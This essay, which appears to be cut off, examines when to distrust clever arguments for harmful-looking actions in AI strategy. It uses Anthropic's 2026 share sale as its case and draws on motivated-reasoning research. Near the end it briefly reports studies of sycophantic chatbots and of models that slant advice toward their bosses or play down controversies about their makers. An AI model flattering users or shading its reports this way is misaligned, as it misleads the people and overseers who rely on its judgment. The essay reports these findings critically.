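# When to distrust clever arguments for seemingly harmful actions in AI strategy

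## What a reversal argument is

A reversal argument is an argument that a seemingly harmful action is good on balance, or that a seemingly good one is harmful. Such arguments are common in AI strategy, the study of what companies, governments and researchers should do as AI systems grow more capable. People use them to defend starting new AI companies, training larger models and opposing a pause in development. Some of these arguments may well be right, but many come from people who stand to gain if others accept them, and an outsider usually has no quick way to check whether they are right.

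The AI company Anthropic is a clear example. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, as Nolan reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI systems to behave well reliably, and that the results of deploying untrustworthy ones "could be catastrophic". It then argued that safety researchers, including its own, needed to work with the most powerful models, because some of the worst dangers might appear only in systems near human level and some safety techniques work only on large models. It also argued that if future models turned out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models were likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

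By 2026 Anthropic was a leader in the field. In October it filed to sell shares to the public. The cover pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) give its legal purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In the filing, the company also warns investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Yet Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), identified recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable ones, as the core of the business plan. He put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*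 (2026) describes a paradox in which Anthropic, by its own account, must make AI more powerful to make it safer.

Amodei (2026) gives the company's answer in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that by building AI carefully, Anthropic can make the overall risk lower than if the company did not exist. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and he wants the whole industry to slow down. But he rejects a pause and concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". So Anthropic accepts some acceleration in exchange for the influence it hopes to have.

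### The general form

Most reversal arguments in defense of a harmful-looking action have the same skeleton:

1. Action A does some harm directly.
2. Without A, a larger harm is likely.
3. A indirectly prevents the larger harm, or makes it less likely or less severe.
4. The harm that A prevents outweighs the harm that A does.

If all four premises hold, A is good on balance. The logic is sound, so any dispute has to be about the premises.

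A direct effect is what an action does by itself. When Anthropic trains a more capable model, the direct effect is that the model exists, with whatever dangers it carries. An indirect effect comes about through other people's later responses or through later events. For example, Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls the wider pattern the "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy each other's good behavior to win staff, customers and public approval.

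Indirect effects can be larger than direct ones, and they can be harmful as well as good. Amodei thinks a company does more to pull its rivals toward better practices when it is at the front. Such a company also gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Both effects work through the managers of competing firms, so anyone who counts the first has to count the second. Premise 4 is therefore harder to establish than it looks, because the harm from A includes its indirect harms. The premise also depends on a comparison with a world in which Anthropic was never founded, which nobody can observe.

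Two reversal arguments recur in AI strategy. The race argument is that a careful developer should build dangerous AI first so that a careless one does not. The race is between frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, and the goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The overhang argument, by contrast, is that an action that looks good, such as a cautious pause in AI development, could cause harm. An overhang is unused capacity, above all computing hardware, that would let AI capabilities jump quickly once a limit is lifted. If chips pile up during a pause, capabilities could leap suddenly when it ends, so on this view steady progress now is safer.

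Critics of the frontier developers make reversal arguments too. Some argue that founding a company full of safety-minded people, which looks beneficial, is harmful because it adds a strong competitor to the race and draws cautious researchers into speeding it up. This argument also depends on an indirect effect outweighing a visible direct one, and it needs the same scrutiny.

### Three complaints that people confuse

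People who distrust a reversal argument may object that it is convenient for its author, that it is so flexible it could support anything, or that it depends on too many uncertain steps. An argument can have any one of these faults without the others, though people tend to confuse them in disputes.

Convenience is easiest to see in Anthropic's case. According to Nolan, its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the close of the first day of trading in November 2026, and later slipped closer to $1 trillion. More than 100 protesters stood outside its headquarters on that first day. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Ortutay reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) that the company presented the share sale itself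 as a step toward reducing the risks of AI. When the safest course for humanity also makes a company's owners rich, it is reasonable to suspect a rationalization, which is an argument someone produces to defend a conclusion they already reached for other reasons.

The word describes where an argument came from and doesn't settle whether its conclusion is true. For example, a roofer might urge a homeowner to tear off a roof that looks sound, because rot underneath will soon bring down the rafters. He profits if she believes him, but his claim is specific and has few steps, and she can settle it by spending an hour in the attic.

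Anthropic has a reply to the charge of convenience. Amodei writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Such sacrifices count as evidence against the charge, since a story made up to protect profits would rarely require giving them up. How much they count depends on how large they were compared with what the company kept. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that its expectation of rapid AI progress might be partly due to bias from its own work.

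A pattern of reasoning is faulty if it can justify too many different conclusions, whoever uses it. In *Galaxy brain resistance*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, uses the title phrase for how hard it is for people to use a style of argument to justify whatever they already wanted. "Hardship builds character" has very little of this resistance. The argument takes only one step, and a retired teacher with nothing to gain might use it to defend cold dormitories, but it would defend hunger or beatings equally well.

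The claim that someone worse will otherwise build it has a similar weakness, because every frontier developer can make it about the others. It is also suspicious that people can argue for careful developers at the frontier whatever the evidence shows, citing AI's benefits if it looks safe and the need for careful builders if it looks dangerous. Anthropic's version is less flexible, at least on paper. In 2023 the company wrote that if AI safety is essentially unsolvable, nobody should develop very advanced systems, and its own job would be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm. Amodei still says that the company would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. But Anthropic also warned in the 2023 document that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs could be sudden and hard to spot. The condition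 for stopping is therefore only a weak limit on the argument, since the company might not recognize that it has been met until too late.

The company's conduct has also shifted. In 2023 it said it had begun releasing Claude once the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed, and that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. By 2026 its chief executive was writing that the strategy works better when the company is in the lead. Circumstances had changed greatly in between, and the shift may have been a sensible response. But the company gave the same broad reasoning when it held back and when it led, so an outsider can't predict from the reasoning alone what it will do next.

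The complaint about uncertain steps can apply even when the motive and the pattern of reasoning are fine. An ecologist with no money at stake might propose releasing a foreign beetle to save native plants. Her reasoning would not justify releasing just any insect. But the plan works only if the beetle survives the winter, eats the invasive weed, leaves the native plants alone and spreads faster than the weed does. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the rest, all four would hold only about 41% of the time.

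Anthropic's argument has at least as many steps. Work on frontier models has to yield safety methods that researchers could not have found on smaller ones. The methods have to keep working on more powerful systems. Other developers, including the careless ones who worry Anthropic most, have to adopt them in time. And the reduction in risk has to exceed whatever risk the company adds by speeding up the field. Each step that must succeed weakens the argument, though some of these steps have evidence behind them. Anthropic also does not need all of its hopes to come true, because it can reduce risk through public warnings or by supporting regulation, and these separate routes to the same benefit strengthen its argument.

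Each complaint needs its own answer. Proof that Amodei is sincere would not show that careless rivals will adopt his company's methods. Likewise, a critic who points to the $1.76 trillion gives a reason to check the premises but does not refute any of them.

### Why blanket rules fail

Some reversal arguments are correct, so it would be a mistake to reject them all. In a controlled burn, foresters set fire to dry undergrowth in mild, damp weather. The direct effects are smoke, scorched ground and some danger that the fire escapes. The indirect effect is that a later wildfire has less fuel and burns less fiercely. Someone who refused on principle to light fires in forests would sometimes cause larger ones. Refusing every action that does direct harm would also rule out surgery and vaccination. If AI strategy contains even one argument as good as the case for controlled burning, refusing to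 consider it could do great harm.

The opposite rule, to accept any argument one cannot refute on the spot, is a bad one because most people cannot refute a prepared speaker on the speaker's own subject. A listener who followed it would support a pause after hearing a skilled advocate of pausing, oppose it after hearing a skilled account of overhangs, and end up acting on whichever came last. The people who argue best, or who can pay others to argue well, would control decisions. Frontier developers are well placed to do both, since they employ many of the experts and hold much of the private information needed for a rebuttal.

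A persuasive argument is evidence for its conclusion only to the extent that it would be less likely to appear if the conclusion were false. Suppose a listener thinks an action is as likely to be good as bad. A company that profits from the action might produce a persuasive case for it 90% of the time if the action were good and 80% of the time if it were bad. Hearing that case should raise the listener's confidence that the action is good from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. An analyst with nothing to gain might produce the same case 60% of the time if the action were good and only 10% of the time if it were bad. Hearing it from her should raise the listener's confidence to about 86%. These figures are invented, but they show how an argument can be weaker evidence, without being refuted, when the speaker benefits from its conclusion. An argument is also weaker evidence when its reasoning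 could support any conclusion, because such reasoning is available whether the conclusion is true or false. A long chain of uncertain steps is a separate problem, because even a listener who trusts the speaker completely should doubt that every step will hold.

Foresters can compare burned land with unburned land after each fire season, but Anthropic's strategy can't be tested repeatedly in this way. To decide how far to trust its reversal argument, observers have to look for conduct they would expect if the argument were sound but not if it were a rationalization. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. That reveals little, because a sincere strategist who feared less careful rivals would refuse to slow down alone, and so would a company that cared only about profit. Anthropic's decision to admit embedded evaluators,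 outside inspectors with access much like an employee's, is more informative because they may find things that embarrass the company. But Anthropic courts business customers by stressing safety, as Ortutay notes, and a purely commercial company might accept the inspectors for the sake of its reputation.

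## How a wanted conclusion shapes reasoning

People who make convenient arguments often believe them. In motivated reasoning, wanting a particular conclusion biases how a person searches for and weighs evidence, usually without the person noticing. An executive who has talked himself into a strategy will therefore come across as sincere, because he believes what he is saying.

### How the bias gets in

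*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review of several decades of psychological experiments, gives the standard account. Kunda argued that people who want a conclusion still try to be rational. They look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accept the conclusion only if they find one. But wanting the conclusion affects which facts they recall and which rules of inference they apply, so they end up with a one-sided selection that feels complete. They do not realize that if they had wanted a different conclusion, they would have recalled other facts and might have justified the opposite view.

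In some of the experiments Kunda reviewed, researchers led one group to think that introversion was desirable and another to think that extraversion was. People in the first group recalled introverted episodes from their own lives faster and listed more of them. But extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait they had been led to think desirable. People can believe what they want only to the extent that they can find reasons for it.

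The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described two standards of evidence. When people like a claim, they ask whether they can believe it, and they can find some support for nearly any claim. When they dislike one, they ask whether they must believe it, and nearly all evidence has a flaw that lets them answer no.

In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested how a wanted conclusion affects when people stop looking for evidence. In one experiment, which appears in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, they told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see if it changed color. The strip was ordinary paper, so it never changed. People who thought a change meant good health waited longer than people who thought it meant the deficiency. In another experiment,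 people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with unflattering information about him. Those who liked him kept turning cards over in the hope of finding something good, while those who disliked him soon stopped, according to a summary quoted by Decision Science News.

Someone who stops looking for evidence early can be misled even if every fact they see is true. Suppose each new piece of evidence is equally likely to favor a conclusion or oppose it. A person who stops as soon as the favorable pieces outnumber the unfavorable ones will stop within five pieces 69% of the time.

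Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, admitted that political scientists, too, accept findings that confirm their hypotheses more or less at face value. When a result contradicts their hypotheses, they look for flaws in the study and recode variables, and they rethink their beliefs only if that fails.

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reports that people remember welcome information better, but that the average effect is small and varies a good deal between studies. People also tend to seek out information they agree with, though some seek out opposing information to argue against it. The evidence for motivated reasoning is clearest in how people judge information once they have it.

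### Why harsh scrutiny is not proof of bias

In much of this research, it is hard to tell whether people reject unwelcome evidence because of what they want or because of what they already believe, since people usually believe what they want to be true. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand made this objection in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020). Researchers commonly show Democrats and Republicans the same evidence and compare their verdicts. But the two groups differ in their prior beliefs as well as their wishes, and it is reasonable to doubt a study that contradicts a great deal of other evidence.

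Two readers can judge the same study so differently that each looks biased to the other, even if neither wants a particular conclusion. Suppose they agree that half of all studies are good and report the truth 90% of the time, while the rest are no better than a coin toss. One reader is 95% sure that a certain policy works, and the other is 95% sure that it does not. A new study finds that it works. By the ordinary rules of probability, the first reader should now think there is a 63% chance that the study is a good one, and the second should put the chance at 22%.

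Hutmacher and colleagues think most real bias comes from a mix of what people believe and what they want. They cite an experiment by Celniker and Ditto (2024), who asked people what they believed about a policy and what they wanted, then had them rate the methods of an invented study of it. Some saw the study's results before rating it and others did not. Beliefs and wishes each contributed to biased ratings. But people may believe something because they want it to be true, or want it because they believe it, so measuring both does not fully separate them.

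A lab's researchers may dismiss a paper on the dangers of their approach because they have honestly reached a different view, so their harshness toward it does not show that money or status has influenced them.

### Experiments that assign the interest by lot

Randomly assigning people to sides avoids this problem. The two sides then start out with the same beliefs on average, so any later gap comes from the assignment.

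Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues ran a series of such experiments on an injury case from Texas. Autor (2006) describes the design in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. One participant played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a collision, and another played the car driver being sued. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew that the other had them too. Each then guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy, and named a fair settlement. They had 30 minutes to agree on a payment, and legal fees rose every five minutes. If they failed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

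*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used this case with 98 MBA students. Among the 26 pairs who bargained in the ordinary way, plaintiffs' guesses of the award averaged $21,783 higher than defendants', and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. The other pairs first did an exercise meant to reduce the bias, and it largely worked. Across the whole sample, the two guesses were on average $41,800 apart in pairs that failed to settle and $6,562 apart in pairs that settled. The bias hurt the students' own results, which counted toward their grades, because pairs that failed to settle paid the maximum in fees.

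The same three researchers and Colin Camerer showed when the bias arises in an earlier experiment, published in 1995. Some participants learned their role before they read the file. Others read it and wrote down their guesses before learning which side they were on. Everyone faced the same incentives once the bargaining began. Of the pairs who had known their roles from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), which lists the results of this and similar experiments, reports that knowing the roles in advance widened the gap between the two sides' guesses by $25,491, in a sample of 94.

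So an interest in the conclusion seems to bias people mostly while they are taking in the evidence. Kunda's review supports this. In experiments by Philip Tetlock, people who expected to justify their judgments were less biased, but only if they knew this before they saw the information. In AI strategy, few people can read the evidence before they know which conclusion serves their interest. A researcher who joins a frontier developer, for example, will do most of her reading about its strategy as an employee.

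The direction of the bias is much better established than its size, and the original numbers are probably too high. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Advance knowledge of roles again made settlement less likely, but the effect was much smaller, and one of their statistical tests favored the hypothesis of no effect. They still judged the replication a success. Schwardmann and colleagues report that the effect on views of a fair settlement fell from 1.09 standard deviations to 0.65, and the effect on guesses about the judge fell from 0.93 to 0.39.

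Schwardmann and colleagues ran their own experiments at four international debating competitions between 2019 and 2021, surveying 473 debaters from 58 countries on 19 motions. The organizers announced a motion, assigned each team at random to argue for or against it, and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true, each of which would help one side. One motion regretted the EU's introduction of free movement, and one statement for it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen Area. Debaters also estimated the probability that teams on the proposing side would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms. Accurate estimates on both questions improved their chance of winning a cash prize. Debaters also divided money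 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

Before the competition, the two sides had the same beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, each side rated the facts that suited it about 7 percentage points more likely than the opposing side did. Each also put its own position's chance of winning in other rooms about 6 points higher than the opposing side did. The gap in donations was too small to distinguish from chance. Both gaps in belief were roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, and the average gap across all three measures was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies.

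An hour of hearing the other side did little to close the gaps. After the debate, the gap was about 5 points on the facts and about 8 on the chance of winning. Debaters had listened, because they could now name more of their opponents' arguments. At the two online competitions, the researchers asked about the facts again on the second day, and most of the gap was still there.

This was partly because debaters had spent their preparation time finding arguments for their own side and did not allow for this when they judged the question. This can happen without greed or even a strong wish to reach a particular conclusion. A policy team whose job is to argue for its company's strategy could overrate the case in the same way, even if its members don't care about the share price. Debaters who happened to agree with the side they drew also scored higher, so believing one's own case may bring some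 reward.

Money can have a similar effect. In an experiment by Chen and Gesche (2017), some of the 99 participants could earn a commission by recommending a particular investment. When they later chose for themselves, they were 17 percentage points more likely to pick that investment than participants who weren't offered a commission.

### Whether skill protects

Debaters are practiced at seeing both sides of a question, and experience helped them a little. Those with more than the median number of years in debating had a gap of about 4 points on factual beliefs, compared with 10 for the rest. But they were just as overconfident about the strength of the side they had drawn. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, which could have been chance, and the gap on factual beliefs did not fall.

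Knowing about the bias does not seem to be enough to prevent it. Judges at the online competitions predicted that debaters would persuade themselves, and even overestimated the effect on factual beliefs, but the debaters still did it. Babcock and colleagues had earlier found that telling bargainers about the bias did not affect its size or how often they settled. The bargainers expected the bias in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune.

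Professional experience does not reliably remove the bias. Landeo (2014) concluded in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* that the bias generally survives experience of litigation. In *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995), only people playing roles they knew well from experience were too optimistic about the likely outcome. Babcock and colleagues suggest that practice teaches so little because a lawyer who keeps losing cases she expected to win can blame the judges, and it would take many such losses before she doubted her own judgment.

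Some psychologists go further and argue that intelligence makes the bias worse. The best-known evidence comes from *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic, 2017), in which 1,111 American adults were given a table of results and asked what it showed. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while among patients who did not use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream looks effective at first because 223 is the largest number. People who were good with numbers were more likely to notice that the users had done worse.

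Other participants saw the same figures presented as data on whether crime rose or fell in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns. Numeracy again helped people find the correct answer when it suited their politics, but helped much less when it did not, so the most numerate Democrats and Republicans disagreed the most. The researchers proposed that numerate people do the harder calculation only when they dislike the easy answer.

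That result has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no such link in their 2023 paper, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*. The objection about prior beliefs also applies to the original study, because the researchers did not assign participants their politics. Hutmacher and colleagues describe the field as still divided. Some studies link scientific reasoning skills and open-minded thinking to less bias, others find that able people use their skills to defend what they already believed, and some recent work finds no stable differences between individuals. The evidence does not show that clever people are generally more biased, but it also gives little reason to assume that a researcher's brilliance keeps her arguments free of bias.

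### Chatbots that agree

Kunda argued that motivated reasoning is limited mainly by people's need to find a justification for the conclusion they want. A chatbot can now supply one in seconds, and many chatbots tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to an agreeable version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

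*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) found the same pattern on political questions in three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and saw it as unbiased. The researchers controlled how the chatbot behaved, so prior beliefs alone cannot explain the difference.

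Neither study involved executives or strategic decisions. But AI companies use their own models heavily, and someone drafting the case for a faster release could easily ask one whether the reasoning holds. If the model tends to agree, its approval will make that person more confident even though it is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

### From students to executives

The situation that produced bias in these experiments is common in AI companies. The debaters had only 15 minutes and did not choose their side, while executives spend years arguing for their own strategy to recruits, regulators and investors. Hutmacher and colleagues note that motivated reasoning seems most common when information is ambiguous, and forecasts about advanced AI are very ambiguous. They also note that reality limits motivated reasoning. Someone who overrates his own athletic talent soon loses a race,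 but a company that overrates its ability to make AI safe may not discover its mistake until it is too late to correct it.

Some evidence comes from professionals at work. Schwardmann and colleagues cite Huffman and others (2019), who found that managers misremembered past performance feedback in ways that kept them overconfident. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania that found a self-serving bias in judgments of what was fair. Autor points out that this study was not an experiment and that the answers may have been partly strategic.

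The effect of very large stakes is harder to judge. The debating experiments varied the reward for being accurate, and only up to 50 euros. No one has randomly assigned people a fortune that depends on a particular conclusion. Some errors, such as ordering too many chips, also lose executives a lot of money, which should keep them fairly honest with themselves about those decisions. They face much less of this pressure when judging whether their company's existence makes humanity safer. Bias is probably worse on questions like that, though no experiment has tested this.

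Executives also differ from the debaters because they chose their side. Anthropic's founders were worried about AI safety before they had a company, so the company's later value cannot explain why they first became worried, though it might help explain why they still are. The same applies to a critic who opposed the company from the start and has since built a career on opposing it.

The shifts in the debating study were modest. A 7-point shift can change a close decision, but it will not turn a firm no into a yes. It could matter more in an argument with several steps. If four independent premises each have a 60% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 13%. Someone who overrates each premise by 7 points will put that chance at about 20%.

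## When self-interest and strategy point the same way

Motivated reasoning is one reason to be wary when the strategy that is supposedly best for the world also suits the strategist. Another reason, independent of psychology, is that such coincidences are rare, because the option that does best by one standard usually does not do best by another.

*Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (Gregory Lewis, 2016) makes the point with an imaginary conversation. Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor answers that she mainly cares about human welfare. Oliver then says that giving to the opera is best for human welfare too. This is suspicious convergence, because the option Oliver already favored also turns out to be best by a quite different standard.

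Lewis was writing for effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and he thought they did this often. Some supported charities for the global poor, became convinced that the far future mattered overwhelmingly more, and then decided that the same charities were also the best way to improve it. Others kept the careers they had chosen before joining the movement and found new reasons for them. Lewis had made such arguments for poverty charities himself, and he doubted that he had decided to stay in medicine on the merits.

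### How rarely one option wins twice

Suppose we score every option by two standards and plot the scores on a graph. If the standards are unrelated, the points form a shapeless cloud, which Lewis calls no convergence. If they match perfectly, the points form a straight line and the same option is always best by both, which is strong convergence. Most pairs of standards show weak convergence, where the points form a rough ellipse. For example, fast runners can usually throw fairly far because general fitness helps with both, but the fastest runner is hardly ever the best thrower.

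The best option by one standard is often not the best by another, partly because of trade-offs. Near the top, getting better at one thing tends to make people worse at the other, so elite athletes train for running or for throwing. Chance can have the same effect even without trade-offs. Only one option is the best by the first standard, but many others are nearly as good. Other factors also affect the second standard, and one of those many options will probably be lucky enough in them to come out ahead. For example, a fast serve helps in tennis, but the players with the fastest serves are not the best players.

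If the two standards are unrelated, the option that wins by the first is no more likely than any other to win by the second, so with N options the chance that it wins by both is 1/N.

For two options whose scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and have a correlation of r, the chance is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The same option is better by both standards when the two differences between the options have the same sign. If those differences are normally distributed with mean zero and correlation r, the probability of this is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. When r = 0.5, arcsin(r) is π/6, so the probability is 1/2 + 1/6, or 2/3.

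Exact answers are hard to find for larger numbers of options, so the pseudonymous writer Gwern estimated them by simulation:

| Number of options | Chance of winning both, standards unrelated | Chance of winning both, r = 0.25 | Correlation needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 58% | 0 |
| 5 | 20% | 30% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 0.78 |
| 20 | 5% | 11% | 0.85 |

An option that isn't the best by both standards can still be good. Gwern warns that "best on both" is an all-or-nothing test that even an excellent all-round candidate will usually fail. It is more useful to ask how much someone loses by sticking with the favorite. If scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.25, the winner by the first standard will on average beat a random pick on the second standard by only a quarter as much as the second standard's own winner does. Oliver's opera may well do some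 good for human welfare, but Eleanor would probably do much better by looking for what helps welfare most.

Lewis lists three conditions that make it less surprising when one option is best by two standards: few options, a close link between the standards, and a few options that score far higher than the rest. An engineer choosing between two job offers may easily find that one is better both for her and for the world. The founders of an AI company had many more options, including university research, government work and campaigning for regulation.

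Defenders of frontier developers can appeal to the third condition. If a few companies will decide how AI develops, jobs there could beat nearly all others in both pay and effect on the world. This is a serious reply, but concentrated influence makes the choice of job matter more whether the effect is good or harmful. If the company makes things worse, its most influential job could be among the worst in the world for safety.

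### How much to discount an interested source

Lewis compares Oliver to a Christian apologist arguing for God's existence to someone undecided. The apologist is friendly and sincere, and her arguments may be persuasive. But she has probably slanted the evidence, so the listener should discount the impression she leaves.

The earlier comparison of a company with a disinterested analyst used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. It started from even odds, but a rare coincidence calls for a lower starting point. Suppose an AI company has ten possible strategies, and the one that suits it best has a 10% chance of being the safest for the world, as it would if profit and safety were unrelated. The company then presents a persuasive case that its strategy is the safest. Say that it would manage this 95% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the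 time if it were false. The listener's belief should become

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.095 / 0.635, or about 15%.

An analyst with no stake in the answer might produce the same case 50% of the time if the claim were true and 5% of the time if it were false. The listener's belief should become

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.050 / 0.095, or about 53%.

Only the ratio between the two rates matters. The company is about 1.6 times as likely to make its case if the claim is true as if it is false, while the analyst is ten times as likely. Five speakers like the company would together provide about as much evidence as one like her, but only if they reached their views independently. Five colleagues who own the same shares and read the same internal memos would provide much less.

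These figures are made up, and the result depends heavily on the 60%. If the company could make a persuasive case for a false claim only 30% of the time, the listener's belief would rise to 26%, and at 90% it would barely change. Nobody knows the right number for a real company. Lewis says the degree of bias is very hard to calculate, and that people who discount too eagerly risk entrenching what they already believe.

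The same reasoning makes an interested source's failures very informative. If the company had every reason to argue for its strategy and still could not produce a persuasive case, the listener's belief should fall from 10% to about 1.4%. Admissions against interest carry extra weight for a similar reason. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was about to join Anthropic and wrote that the technology it and similar companies are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. But people disagree about what counts as an admission. One commenter on his essay observed that many outsiders think AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business.

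### What people at AI companies stand to gain

For the staff of a frontier developer, nearly every personal incentive favors the conclusion that the company should build advanced AI. Salaries are high, and a commenter on Carlsmith's essay put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000. Many employees also hold equity. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* (2026) gives Anthropic's valuation as $380 billion in February 2026. A 0.01% stake was worth $38 million at that valuation, and would be worth $100 million at the late-2026 valuation of about $1 trillion.

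People who plan to give the money away have an interest too. According to another commenter, Anthropic matches its early employees' donations three to one, on up to half their equity. An early employee who gives away $1 million in shares can therefore direct $4 million to charity. She might live modestly and still badly want the share price to rise, and the charities that expect her donations might want that too.

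Self-interest can include status and interesting work as well as money. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, Abraham Rowe (2026) describes turning down highly paid jobs to start a charity. He wrote that it would be "a glorious coincidence" if the most enjoyable and prestigious thing he could do were also the most useful. When he imagined the same jobs at his current pay, or without the access to power, they lost all their appeal. Rowe accepted that a job's appeal and its usefulness are related, since money and influence make it possible to do a lot of good, but he doubted that they were related closely enough to make the coincidence likely.

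Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent about seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is that someone else may build it anyway. But he notes that people can misuse this argument, for instance by adding that they "want to be part of the action". He is also wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on the company doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. Profit and safety can favor the same choices for years, as when customers pay more for a reliable model, and then conflict when the safest choice is to stop selling it.

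Several readers urged Carlsmith to refuse equity, since his work could affect decisions that lower its value. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but decided to accept the equity for now and keep thinking about it. An Anthropic employee who also holds equity replied that it hardly affected his decisions, and that he thought his social environment, his stable high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know influenced him far more. Another reader pointed out that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The experiments on debaters and bargainers support this point, but they also partly support the employee, because the debaters came to favor their assigned side with no money at stake. Refusing equity would remove one source of bias but leave several others.

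Asking an AI model for a neutral opinion does not reliably solve the problem. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), researchers asked models to advise a company on an investment, and used two sentences of the instructions to tell them whether they reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Models that reported to the chief executive slanted their advice toward securing the executive's bonus. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) found that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them.

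### Origin and truth

Lewis accepts that Oliver could be biased and right, so dismissing his claim just because of its origin would be a fallacy. The Bayesian discount avoids this fallacy because it applies to what a listener should infer from the fact that someone made a persuasive case. If the listener can check a premise herself, the speaker's motives no longer matter for that premise, though they still matter for what the speaker left out. A company could present ten accurate findings in favor of its strategy and omit three that count against it, and checking the ten would not reveal the omission.

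For the same reason, Lewis recommends that Eleanor usually keep talking to Oliver. She may be wrong about his bias, and even if she is right, he may know something useful. Lewis advises more caution about accusing Oliver of bias to his face, since he can easily reply that she is biased against the opera.

### Inside knowledge

Oliver might say that opera people favor the opera because they understand it better. AI company staff can say the same with more justification, because they work with unreleased models and see the results of internal safety tests. Carlsmith said that one of his main reasons for joining an AI company was to see directly how frontier AI development works.

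Insiders know much more about some premises than others. An Anthropic researcher may know better than any outsider whether a safety method works on the newest model, but she has no such advantage in judging whether a rival will adopt the method or what the industry would look like if Anthropic had never existed. A listener can reasonably trust her a good deal on the first question and much less on the other two. Lewis suggests some signs that help distinguish inside knowledge from bias, such as whether insiders have correctly anticipated shifts in expert opinion.

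### Selection

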